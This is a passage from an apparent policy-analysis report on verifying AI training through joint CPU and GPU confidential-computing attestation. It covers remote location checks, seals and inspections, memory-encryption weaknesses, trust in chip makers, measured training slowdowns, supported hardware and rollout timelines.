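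A chip's location can also be checked remotely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a method in which trusted "landmark" servers send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond of the challenge being sent, the chip must be within 150 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

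This timing check could reveal that somebody has moved a server to another country. It cannot show whether anyone has opened the case, which the prover would do in its own data centre. The check also times whichever computer holds the key, so if the prover has extracted a server's key, an unprotected computer in the same building can give the right answer at the right speed.

### Seals and inspections

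To detect physical attacks, Baker and colleagues suggest putting monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspecting a random sample. The Prover's representatives would accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control. The same approach could protect a host, provided the enclosure covers the memory modules as well as the processors.

Inspectors would need to examine the seals as well as look for suspicious devices. DDRop's device has to stay in the server while the prover uses it, so an inspector might find it. But the prover can remove the TEE.fail equipment as soon as the key has been extracted, and afterwards only a broken seal would show the attack. Technicians would also have to break the seals to replace faulty memory, so the two sides would need a procedure for opening and resealing servers under supervision.

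Random inspections work well against large-scale tampering. Suppose the prover has opened 125 of the 1,250 servers. Each server that the inspectors pick has a 90% chance of being untouched, so the chance that a sample of 29 reveals nothing is roughly:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would therefore catch the prover about 95% of the time. If the prover has opened only one server, they would find it just 2.3% of the time with the same sample. A single server adds little computing power, but it could hold the entire optimizer state of a 70-billion-parameter model or keep the list of machines in the cluster. Inspectors should check servers with such roles on every visit.

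Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance and that demanding tamper-proof hardware sets the bar too high. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards aim to ensure that cheating leaves traces. Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers:

- Commercial actors who want to avoid costs or reporting rules. Ansari expects them mostly to exploit weak firmware or software, so well-implemented secure boot should stop many of them.
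- Well-resourced groups outside government, which could mount selected physical attacks with commercial tools.
- States with semiconductor laboratories, which could take apart and alter individual chips but could hardly do this to thousands of them.

The protection has to make cheating more expensive than complying for the first two tiers, while against states it has to leave evidence that an inspector can find later.

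The published attacks on host memory weaken part of this scheme. The parts cost $159, which any company with a data centre can afford, so physical attacks on the host are within reach of the first tier. These attacks also scale much better than laboratory work on individual chips. On cost alone, today's hosts fail Ansari's test for commercial actors, so protection would have to rely on the risk of being caught. That strengthens the case for seals, which even a domestic regulator would need.

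Seals do not stop software attacks such as Mior or the Milan extraction, which a prover could carry out without opening the case. The verifier would also have to exclude Milan processors, require current firmware and obtain reliable evidence of what software controls the host. On affected machines, that evidence should come from a source other than the processor's own report, such as a separate TPM or an inspector's copy of the installed firmware.

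### Stronger memory encryption

New processors could remove the two weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop by encrypting the same data differently each time it is written and by detecting old data. The first version of SGX did both, but on a server with 2 TB of memory, its method would take up a lot of space and slow many reads. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into methods that scale, and expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

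Providing full freshness for only part of memory might be enough for attestation. A chip maker could limit it to the measurements, page tables and signing keys, which take up far less memory than the training data. This would add modest overhead and make reports harder to forge. The optimizer state would still be open to replay, so the verifier would need the training log to detect a return to old weights.

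Any such change would take years to reach data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features in AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Redesigning the memory encryption of server CPUs could plausibly take as long, and Intel and AMD have little reason to start while they consider physical attacks out of scope. Governance alone is a small market, but demand from cloud customers might give them a reason.

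### Trust in the chip maker

Even perfect hardware leaves the verifier relying on the company that made it. A regulator in the United States might accept Intel's and AMD's assurances about a domestic developer. A rival state would be less willing to do so. Baker and colleagues list six challenges for anyone who wants to rely on the security features of AI chips, and they extend the list to CPUs in the same cluster. Applied to the host, it looks like this:

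| Challenge | How it affects the host |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024 |
| Weak security practices | Chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to test their products, though Intel has worked with Google on TDX |
| Conflict between speed and security | Intel gave up memory freshness in server SGX to support more memory |
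| Untrusted supply chain | The verifier may distrust the companies that design and manufacture the processor |
| Untrusted surroundings | The prover can attach equipment to the server and install its own host software |
| Lack of adaptability | No update can change the start-up code in Milan processors or the encryption engine in current Xeons |

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Server CPUs cost less and an AI server needs fewer of them, but a treaty that required new processors would still affect every declared data centre. Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, though they say existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

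Ansari considers supply-chain compromise more serious than attacks on individual chips when the parties are rival states. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging would be present in an entire production run, and no seal on the server would reveal it.

A government might not need a backdoor if it can compel a chip maker to hand over keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculation. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid recipients to disclose them. A state that obtained the keys could forge attestation reports for its own data centres without physically tampering with a server.

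Baker and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this dependence. The chip maker could disclose its design, and the verifier could confirm that the design has no backdoor and that sampled chips match it. The two sides could create reference measurements together by running an approved start-up sequence in a protected environment, instead of accepting the manufacturer's values. They would also need secure ways to generate keys and to revoke the designer's usual authority to sign new firmware.

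Key generation may be the hardest of these to verify after the fact. Scanning a chip can reveal its circuits but not whether someone at the factory kept a copy of its secret key. Rival states would probably need processors that generate their own keys while representatives of both sides watch, and an independent authority to certify the results.

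## How much does protecting the host and the GPU together slow training?

To attest the CPU and the GPU together, the prover must train inside a confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode. In tests published in June 2026, this setup made each training step take 11% to 48% longer on servers with eight GPUs. Those jobs ran almost entirely on the GPUs. Training that keeps its optimizer on the host probably slows down more, because protection cuts the speed of the link between the CPU and the GPU to about a fifth.

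### Where the delays come from

Protection hardly slows arithmetic on the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 attached to a TDX guest multiplied large matrices at 1,570 trillion operations per second with protection and 1,574 trillion without. A test of GPU memory access ran about 9% slower with protection. The GPU works on unencrypted data inside its own package, so most of the delay arises when data or commands travel between chips.

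| Source of delay | Grows with |
|---|---|
| GPU arithmetic | Almost no delay |
| Memory encryption on the CPU | Data the CPU reads from and writes to memory |
| Virtual-machine exits | Number of requests to the hypervisor |
| Commands to the GPU | Number of commands |
| CPU–GPU transfers | Data moved and number of transfers |
| GPU–GPU transfers | Data moved and number of exchanges |
| Start-up attestation | Number of starts and repeat checks |

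When the GPU driver sets up work for the GPU, it makes requests that cause virtual-machine exits, which are switches from the guest to the hypervisor. Under TDX, these switches go through the TDX module. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) cite tests in which TDX raised the latency of these requests by more than 470%. They found that on an H100 with confidential computing on, launching an operation took 1.42 times as long on average, allocating GPU memory took 5.7 times as long, and freeing it took 10.5 times as long. Training software usually reserves memory once and reuses it, so the slower launches affect training more.

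Protection also makes kernel launches slower on Blackwell. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured 3.5 microseconds per launch without protection and 15.7 with it on one B200, and about 31 with protection when the guest had all eight GPUs. This adds little time to a training step with a lot of arithmetic. At 31 microseconds each, 5,000 launches would take about 0.16 seconds, or about 1% of a 14-second step. The share would be larger in a step with little arithmetic.

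*PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an average slowdown of about 4% from CPU memory encryption in confidential virtual machines, excluding heavy input and output. An optimizer running on the host may slow down more, because Adam's update is mostly memory traffic. The June 2026 tests did not time such an update.

Start-up attestation should slow training only slightly because it typically happens once, although Asad and Grunseid did not measure it. Shang and colleagues' prototype produced its CPU and TPM evidence in about 19 milliseconds, so even a check every five minutes would take little time. Loading a model takes much longer. Before improving the software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected GPU.

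### What the training tests found

Asad and Grunseid trained their own models on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. They ran each job twice on that server, once in a TDX guest with protected GPUs and once in an ordinary virtual machine. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned published models, meaning they trained them further on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA, which needs fewer resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

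Verma and Drean report lost throughput, while Asad and Grunseid report the time per step. The table gives all their results as extra time. For example, a 21% loss of throughput means each step takes 1 / 0.79 = 1.27 times as long.

| Test | GPUs | Workload | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit arithmetic | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |
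| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run. LoRA slows down more than full fine-tuning because the GPUs do less arithmetic in each step while many of the overheads stay the same.

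The gap between the two sets of results is hard to explain because they come from different models and training software. Verma and Drean ran each job only once per mode. Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business. All the hosts had Intel processors, so the results may not hold for AMD's SEV-SNP. Asad and Grunseid's baseline was a virtual machine, so an operator who now runs training directly on the hardware would also face the ordinary slowdown from virtualisation.

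The two pairs also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They tested all-reduce, an operation that adds up values from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total. With four B200s, encryption reduced its speed from 185 to 156 GB/s, so each all-reduce took about 19% longer. This alone could add 1.85 seconds to the 16-bit run only if communication filled about 10 of the original 14 seconds. That is possible when eight GPUs share every layer of a model, but other overheads probably contributed.

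Verma and Drean found that every exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, although Hopper does not encrypt these links. They suspect that setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware causes the delay. Blackwell also loses multicast, a shortcut in which the switches between the GPUs add up the data, because its switches are outside the protected environment and can't read that data. The GPUs have to do the adding themselves.

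In an earlier academic comparison, Yang and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained six image-recognition models on one H100 with a TDX host. Training took 31% longer on average with 64 images per batch, but only 6.7% longer with 1,024. Larger batches gave the GPU more arithmetic to do for each kernel launch and data transfer.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures, with GPT-2-XL taking 41.6 times as long to train on four GPUs as it did without protection. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that supported several protected GPUs in one guest, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own programs running on the GPUs. The tests on real Blackwell hardware have superseded that estimate.

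### Why inference figures look better

Most published measurements are of inference, not training, and they vary more with the software than with the hardware. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 system. Asad and Grunseid measured about 3% on eight B200s with carefully configured software, but 34% to 39% on one B200 with standard software. In Verma and Drean's worst case, a model serving a single user took more than twice as long to produce each word. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found losses below 5% for most typical requests on that older GPU.

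A tuned inference server can run at close to normal speed because the weights stay on the GPUs and only small amounts of text cross the host link. But when several GPUs train a model together, they exchange large gradients in every step. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal performance is therefore weak evidence of how much a prover's training would slow down.

### Moving 140 GB of gradients to the host

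Suppose the optimizer for a 70-billion-parameter model runs on the host. With 2 bytes per gradient, the GPUs must send 70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB to the host in every training cycle. Yin and Wang's speeds for one B300 give these times:

| Path from GPU to host | Measured speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.4 GB/s | 2.4 seconds |
| Protected, one program | 12.1 GB/s | 11.6 seconds |
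| Protected, several programs in parallel | 40.0 GB/s | 3.5 seconds |

The transfer speed depends on the system and the test. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s in one test of a protected B200 and 3.5 GB/s in another. At 3.5 GB/s, the transfer would take 40 seconds.

Returning the updated weights to the GPU takes another 2.5 seconds without protection and 12.4 seconds with it, so the round trip grows from about 5 seconds to 24.

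The example server can share this work among eight GPUs, each with its own link. If every link keeps its full speed, protection lengthens the round trip from 0.6 seconds to 3.0, adding 2.4 seconds to each cycle. This delay matters less for larger batches. At half their peak speed, the eight GPUs need about 47 seconds of arithmetic for a million tokens, and the CPU needs about 6 more for the update, so the delay lengthens the cycle by about 5%. With 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes only 4.7 seconds, and the same delay lengthens the cycle by about 21%.

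This estimate assumes that data transfers and GPU computation don't overlap. Ordinary offloading software does much of the transfer while the GPU computes. Yin and Wang found that protection makes this harder, because a copy that normally runs in the background blocks the program that requested it until the copy is complete. An offloaded run can therefore lose this overlap in addition to having slower transfers.

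Tan and colleagues measured the slowdown on an H100 during LoRA fine-tuning that moved part of the model to host memory. Throughput fell by 14.0% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 36.2% for one with 30 billion, which needed more swapping between the GPU and the host.

Programs that rely on unified memory can slow down far more. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPU operations that used unified memory with protection ran 189 times slower on average than ordinary operations without protection. A prover would have to remove unified memory from its training software or use it sparingly.

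Producing the records that a verifier wants could slow training more than the protection does, since hashing takes 12 seconds per cycle, five times the delay from the encrypted links.

### Recovering the lost time

The simplest remedy is to send fewer, larger messages. PyTorch collects gradients into groups before the GPUs exchange them. Lee and colleagues enlarged each group from 44 MB to about 430 MB, which reduced exchanges per step from 145 to 9. In their emulation, the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to about 3 times. The exact figures no longer matter, but Verma and Drean measured a fixed overhead per exchange on real hardware, which suggests that grouping still helps.

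Software can reduce the number of commands in a similar way. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the host can start them all with one command. Asad and Grunseid built a small test that imitates inference, with 181 launches per step. The protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when operations were launched separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

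*PipeLLM* overlaps encryption with computation by encrypting data before the GPU requests it. Both sides count the messages, so one wrong guess about their order can make everything encrypted after it unusable. Tan and colleagues predict the order from the regular pattern in which AI software swaps layers in and out. When a prediction is wrong, their system reorders the requests or sends empty messages to resynchronize the counter. The largest throughput loss in their tests fell from 88.2% to under 19.6%. The 88.2% loss came from inference with a model too large for the GPU's memory, but the method also works for fine-tuning. It should also suit offloaded training, which moves the weights in much the same order every cycle.

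Parallel encryption can recover most of the lost bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid found that extra threads in one program do not help, and that 16 threads roughly halved host-to-GPU speed. Yin and Wang instead opened several sessions with the GPU, which raised GPU-to-host speed from 12.1 to 40.0 GB/s. Eight sessions took 5.2 seconds to open and 3.9 to close, so the software has to keep them open. With this and other changes, the model that had taken 287 seconds to load took 8.4.

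Researchers disagree about what limits the speed of a single session. Tan and colleagues blame the CPU's encryption speed. Yin and Wang blame the GPU's small number of secure copy channels, arguing that switching off the CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced the speed by only 3.4%. If Yin and Wang are right, a faster CPU would not solve the problem.

Other designs avoid some of the encryption. Lee and colleagues describe Fastrack, in which the data owner shares a key with the GPU, so the CPU can pass on encrypted data without decrypting and re-encrypting it. This would complicate governance, because software in the guest could no longer inspect the training data. *GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for collaborative training. In tests with TDX and an H100, the system moved a 512 MiB block of training data at least four times as fast as conventional transmission.

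Direct device access through TDISP should help offloaded training the most. It would remove the bounce buffer and software encryption, so moving 140 GB could take close to the ordinary 2.4 seconds. It would not remove the delays between GPUs or the slowdown from encrypting host memory. Asad and Grunseid lacked hardware and driver support for it, and *CVM-Store* (2026) described TDISP in October 2026 as not widely available commercially.

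### Thousands of GPUs

No one has published a measurement of how much protecting the host and GPU together slows training on thousands of GPUs. The largest training tests on real hardware used eight GPUs in one server. NVIDIA says its Rubin generation performs comparably to unencrypted systems, but gives no training figures for a large cluster.

Training could slow down much more on larger clusters than on a single server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the direct path between GPUs and network cards, so gradients must go from one GPU to its host, across the network to another host, and then to that host's GPU. Each network card can carry 100 GB/s, but the protected link to the host carries about 12 GB/s for a single program.

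Suppose all 1,250 servers in Gloria Z's data centre train copies of the 70-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients after every step. Each GPU handles an eighth of the gradients, or 17.5 GB, and sends about twice that under a common method of combining them. Sending 35 GB takes 0.35 seconds at 100 GB/s and 2.9 seconds at 12 GB/s. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 0.6 seconds, so as a rough estimate, each step would grow from about 1 second to 3.5 seconds.

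Real clusters divide the work in ways that reduce this traffic, and they can overlap some of it with computation. Parallel sessions would also help, and direct access for both the GPU and the network card could let the traffic bypass the host. But a prover protecting a cluster of this size with the hardware in these tests might face a far greater slowdown than the 11% to 48% measured on one server.

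## Which machines support joint attestation, and what would a rollout take?

In late 2026, an operator can attest the host and the GPUs together on many servers that pair a recent Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs. Large AI companies also use racks with Arm-based hosts and accelerators from other makers, but there is much less public evidence of joint attestation on these. Most commercial services that use joint attestation run already trained models, so there is little experience of using it for training.

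### Supported combinations

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* covers confidential containers, which are packaged applications that run inside a confidential virtual machine. It lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, which use SEV-SNP, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, which use TDX. The example server's Xeons are Granite Rapids chips. The table combines this list with NVIDIA's other documents and Sina's report on its October 2026 launch.

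| System | Host processor | GPUs in one protected environment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Intel or AMD | 1, or 8 with unencrypted NVLink | Supported |
| B200 | Intel or AMD | 1, or up to 8 | Supported |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Intel or AMD | 1 | Supported |
| B300 | Intel in published tests | Up to 8 | Supported by NVIDIA, but missing from the container list |
| HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 | x86 (DGX: Intel) | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
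| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Arm-based Grace | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Arm-based Vera | 72 | Advertised as one security domain |
| DGX Spark | Arm-based GB10 | None | Not supported |

The lists don't fully cover the example server, a DGX B300. Its processors qualify, NVIDIA says that eight B300s can work together with encrypted NVLink, and Verma and Drean have trained models on such a system. But the container list omits the B300, and Intel names only the H100 and B200 as GPUs that it and its customers have verified with its combined attestation service, though it says other GPUs may work. A verifier would want a successful test on B300s before relying on the service.

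NVIDIA lists processors and GPUs separately, so the lists do not guarantee that a particular server will work. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* states that each server platform needs its own validation. Before a guest starts, the host has to check the processor's confidential-computing features, secure boot, memory encryption, the GPU's firmware and the software that launches the guest. When attestation is used for governance, the prover's host would run these checks, so passing them would be weak evidence unless the verifier had also measured the host.

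Processor names also need checking. NVIDIA's validated profile for a Dell server describes its AMD EPYC 9555 processors as Genoa, but AMD sells the 9555 as part of the next generation, Turin, and NVIDIA's requirements for the H100 give Genoa model numbers in the form 9XX4. The difference matters to a verifier because known attacks and firmware fixes vary by generation.

Being on NVIDIA's list also doesn't make a processor suitable for governance. The list includes Milan, which a verifier would have to exclude because of Shen and Qin's key extraction.

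NVIDIA supports confidential containers only on hosts where every GPU is in confidential mode. This condition would help a verifier, but NVIDIA doesn't describe any mechanism that would stop an owner from ignoring it. The software is also still maturing. According to NVIDIA, Red Hat classifies confidential GPU features in its own container product as a technology preview.

### Arm-based hosts

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks pair Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based CPU. NVIDIA says OpenAI runs some ChatGPT inference on these racks in Google Cloud, and that Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, uses GB300 racks for training. It does not say that either company uses confidential mode.

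According to Sina, NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, and Google Cloud is adding support on its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks. NVIDIA announced this together with Confidential Bare Metal, which does not use virtual machines, so the announcement doesn't establish that Grace can run confidential virtual machines. *Supported Platforms* lists no Arm-based host. NVIDIA may have another way to measure a Grace host, but until it documents what that host signs, a verifier should assume the host is outside the governance boundary.

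There is more evidence for Vera, Grace's successor, which has its own confidential-computing feature. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. But NVIDIA's product page gives details only for the GPUs, stating that their execution, memory and registers are protected. It does not specify whether Vera runs confidential virtual machines or what an attestation report from Vera would measure.

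Vera would probably also change whom the verifier has to trust. If NVIDIA certifies both the CPUs and the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, it could bind their reports together more easily, but anyone with NVIDIA's keys could forge all the evidence.

Ansari treats Arm's technology for confidential virtual machines as an edge case for governance, potentially useful for monitoring small devices but not for training in data centres in the near term. But whatever technology Vera uses, Arm-based processors are already the host CPUs in some of NVIDIA's largest systems, so a scheme that accepted only Intel and AMD hosts would exclude those systems.

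The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, matters much less. It doesn't support confidential computing, but according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, that limitation is specific to the GB10 chip and doesn't extend to all systems that combine Grace and Blackwell.

### Accelerators from other companies

Google and Amazon design their own AI accelerators, TPUs and Trainium respectively. Gloria Z reports that Google and Apple mention protected environments for GPUs and TPUs in their designs for private AI services. Amazon's Nitro System isolates virtual machines and is designed to keep Amazon's staff out of them. An outside company has checked the restrictions on staff access, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

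Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe how to use an accelerator that has no confidential-computing features by attaching it to the CPU's trusted execution environment as an extension. This could in principle work for many kinds of chip, but an accelerator attached this way need not sign its own report. The verifier would then depend on the host for evidence about both the host and the accelerator.

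Google and Amazon also run the data centres where most of these chips operate. If one of them were the prover, it might also be the root authority for its accelerators' certificates. A valid signature would then prove very little unless an independent party had supervised how the company generated and stored its keys.

AMD's and Huawei's accelerators would need different attestation services from the ones described here, because Intel's list of verified GPUs contains only NVIDIA models and the token format from Kostal and colleagues is also for NVIDIA GPUs. Huawei would matter most in an agreement that included China. Gloria Z notes that Tencent already offers confidential virtual machines, so part of the technology is already sold in China. But a foreign verifier would need trustworthy certificates and reference values for Huawei's chips, just as a Chinese verifier would for Intel's and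 NVIDIA's.

### Commercial use is mostly inference

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil all run private AI services in production, according to Gloria Z. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service to keep users' requests hidden from Apple, and NVIDIA says its GPUs will help expand the service. NVIDIA's other examples include Deepgram, which protects voice recordings and model weights, and a project by Dell and SpaceXAI to protect weights on customers' premises.

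Cloud companies that support NVIDIA's technology include Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, according to Sina. Google offers a preview of its Gemini models on hardware at customers' own sites. NVIDIA says confidential computing keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted there.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate copy of a model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs the model so that independent auditors can confirm it does not record or leak customers' data. A governance verifier needs the same kind of access to the software.

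Almost all of these services run finished models, and the Gemini preview adds only fine-tuning. None of the announcements describes a developer training a frontier model from scratch in confidential mode. Confidential Bare Metal may come closest, because NVIDIA aims it at frontier developers. Sina's report refers only to "sensitive workloads", which could include training.

### A design for confidential inference

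Pattern Labs, an AI security company, wrote its design with Anthropic for cases where the model's owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide the prompts, and the cloud company wants to show that it can see neither. The weights and prompts stay encrypted until they reach a trusted execution environment. A key management service can release the decryption keys only after checking that environment's attestation.

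The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design doesn't cover training or the security of the links between accelerators, both of which a training verifier needs covered. Those links carry the gradients in a large training run.

The design also allows two roles for the host. In one, the CPU decrypts the data inside its own protected environment and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, much as the example server does. In the other, only the accelerator has the key, so the CPU passes along data it cannot read, and the host software doesn't need a protected environment.

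The second version could satisfy a customer while leaving the host's computation unseen. NVIDIA's current design still needs a protected guest to run the GPU driver, but cloud companies might prefer a simpler arrangement if chip makers offered one. Gloria Z hopes that governance can build on commercial products, but this is less likely to work for the host than for the GPU, because customers may stop paying for an attested host.

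Protecting weights from theft is another reason for developers to use confidential computing, including during training. A RAND report defines five security levels for model weights and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of such a model may want to keep its weights sealed from the start of training, so that even the owner's staff cannot read them directly. That would require confidential training.

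However, RAND's recommendation also requires protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD don't promise. Developers who followed the recommendation would have a reason to demand stronger hardware, and governance would benefit too.

### Confidential computing can span several GPUs

Some governance papers still treat confidential computing as limited to one GPU. In April 2026, Ansari repeated an earlier statement that current products do not support multi-GPU jobs, and concluded that these products suit checks on a single GPU better than full training runs.

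NVIDIA's documents contradict this. Its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) already listed Hopper's eight-GPU mode in August 2025. According to its announcement of that mode's general release, attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

The August 2025 notes listed only a single-GPU mode for the B200. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported working systems with eight B200s and a newer driver, and NVIDIA listed that support by July 2026.

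Ansari's broader concern still holds, because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Gloria Z's hypothetical data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 protected environments of eight GPUs each, or about 139 racks of 72. The verifier would have to combine the evidence from all of them and check the network between them. Products can now attest a server or a rack as one unit, rather than only a single GPU, but none can attest a whole cluster that way.

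Ansari also considers SEV-SNP less relevant than TDX because SEV-SNP's attestation is mainly on the CPU side, but joint attestation needs that CPU evidence. NVIDIA supports either technology on the host.

### Servers without support, and servers with it switched off

NVIDIA GPUs older than the Hopper generation have no confidential mode, and no update can add one. Some newer GPUs are in servers with unsuitable hosts. For example, fourth-generation Xeons are common in H100 servers but missing from NVIDIA's lists of supported processors. A verifier would need to inspect such machines in other ways or wait for their owners to replace them.

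Even on a server with the right hardware, the owner has to enable SEV-SNP or TDX in the start-up firmware and the host's operating system, then switch the GPUs to confidential mode. A prover has ordinary reasons not to do this. In training tests, the slowdown was equivalent to losing roughly 1,000 to 3,200 of 10,000 GPUs. Engineers would also lose the GPUs' performance counters, and the Dell profile does not support dividing one GPU among several guests.

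Losing the counters could also complicate other governance proposals. Ansari describes adapting a GPU's existing performance counters as the cheapest way to measure how much computation it does. In confidential mode, NVIDIA would have to give the firmware a secure way to read the counters and sign the totals.

A regulator could require confidential mode and treat a missing report as a possible violation, but it would also need a procedure for genuine faults. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that one firmware version for Hopper servers can make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up in the eight-GPU mode. A server with this fault might fail attestation even though the prover had done nothing wrong.

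### Keeping firmware and reference values current

The compatibility matrix lists combinations of GPU firmware, driver and confidential mode, and the status of the reference values for each. After installing version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware, an operator can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This helps a verifier because a prover can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. It also gives operators a reason to delay an update until they have tested it thoroughly.

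Reference values need maintenance even when the server doesn't change. In Intel's sample token, the certificates for NVIDIA's firmware and driver reference values expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificate is valid until the year 9999. A government that saved a copy of the reference values today would need new certificates within the working life of the server.

The verifier would also need approved measurements for each software combination. NVIDIA's Dell profile uses a 2024 version of the virtual firmware that starts the guest, while *Supported Platforms* lists a 2025 version. The two produce different launch measurements even if the guest runs the same training program. Requiring every prover to use one version would make checking easier, but a flaw in that version would affect every data centre.

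Cryptography built into the chip is harder to update. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that the owner has to replace the hardware if that cryptography becomes obsolete.

Under NVIDIA's profile, the server maker validates the hardware, the data centre operator maintains the host software, and the model provider and platform owner maintain the guest. A separate authority controls the release of decryption keys. When attestation is used for governance, the operator and the model provider may both be the prover, so the verifier would have to approve the guest's measurements itself and decide when an update becomes mandatory.

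### Who would run the attestation service?

The number of checks should not be a problem. If all 1,250 servers in the hypothetical data centre requested a new token every five minutes, the service would receive about four requests per second. Its availability matters more, because an outage could leave an honest prover without valid evidence. Intel warns that customers who do not supply an access key for NVIDIA's service have no guaranteed level of service, and NVIDIA may limit their requests.

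A domestic regulator could use Intel's and NVIDIA's services under a contract that guarantees availability, or run the checking software itself. The Dell profile allows a local cache for the data that this software still needs from NVIDIA, which would let a data centre keep most of its internet connections closed. But the cache would need regular updates, or the software might accept a certificate that NVIDIA had already revoked.

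Rival states would have more reason to run separate attestation services. The signed evidence is the same for everyone, so each side could check it with its own software and compare the results. This would guard against a dishonest or faulty service, but both sides would still depend on the same chip makers' keys.

### How long a rollout might take

Ansari cites a January 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a project that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

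That estimate is for new mechanisms, such as hardware that counts a chip's operations. It applies only partly to joint attestation:

| Change | What it requires | How far the estimate applies |
|---|---|---|
| Joint attestation on supported servers | Settings, updates and testing | Not at all: the features are on sale |
| Joint attestation where the hardware lacks it | New processors or servers | Only the time to spread |
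| GPUs that refuse work from unattested hosts | New GPU firmware, if current chips can run the checks | Probably very little |
| Full memory freshness or built-in compute metering | New chips | Both periods |

A company can release a feature quickly once the hardware exists. NVIDIA, for example, extended protection on its Blackwell B200 from one GPU to eight in less than a year. It had a commercial reason to do so, whereas making GPUs reject unattested hosts would mainly serve governance and might have to be required by law.

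Ansari similarly rates attestation built on existing commercial technology as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research, whereas attestation that could withstand a determined state with physical access still requires research and development. A regulator could therefore require joint attestation on supported servers fairly soon, provided it did not rely on the reports alone to catch a prover willing to attack its own hardware.

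Replacement would take longer for the remaining machines. If a data centre replaced a quarter of its servers each year, the last unsupported server would be gone after four years. Until then, the prover could move undeclared host work to the unsupported servers, so the verifier would need to watch those most closely.

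## Can the host be overseen without trusting its own attestation?

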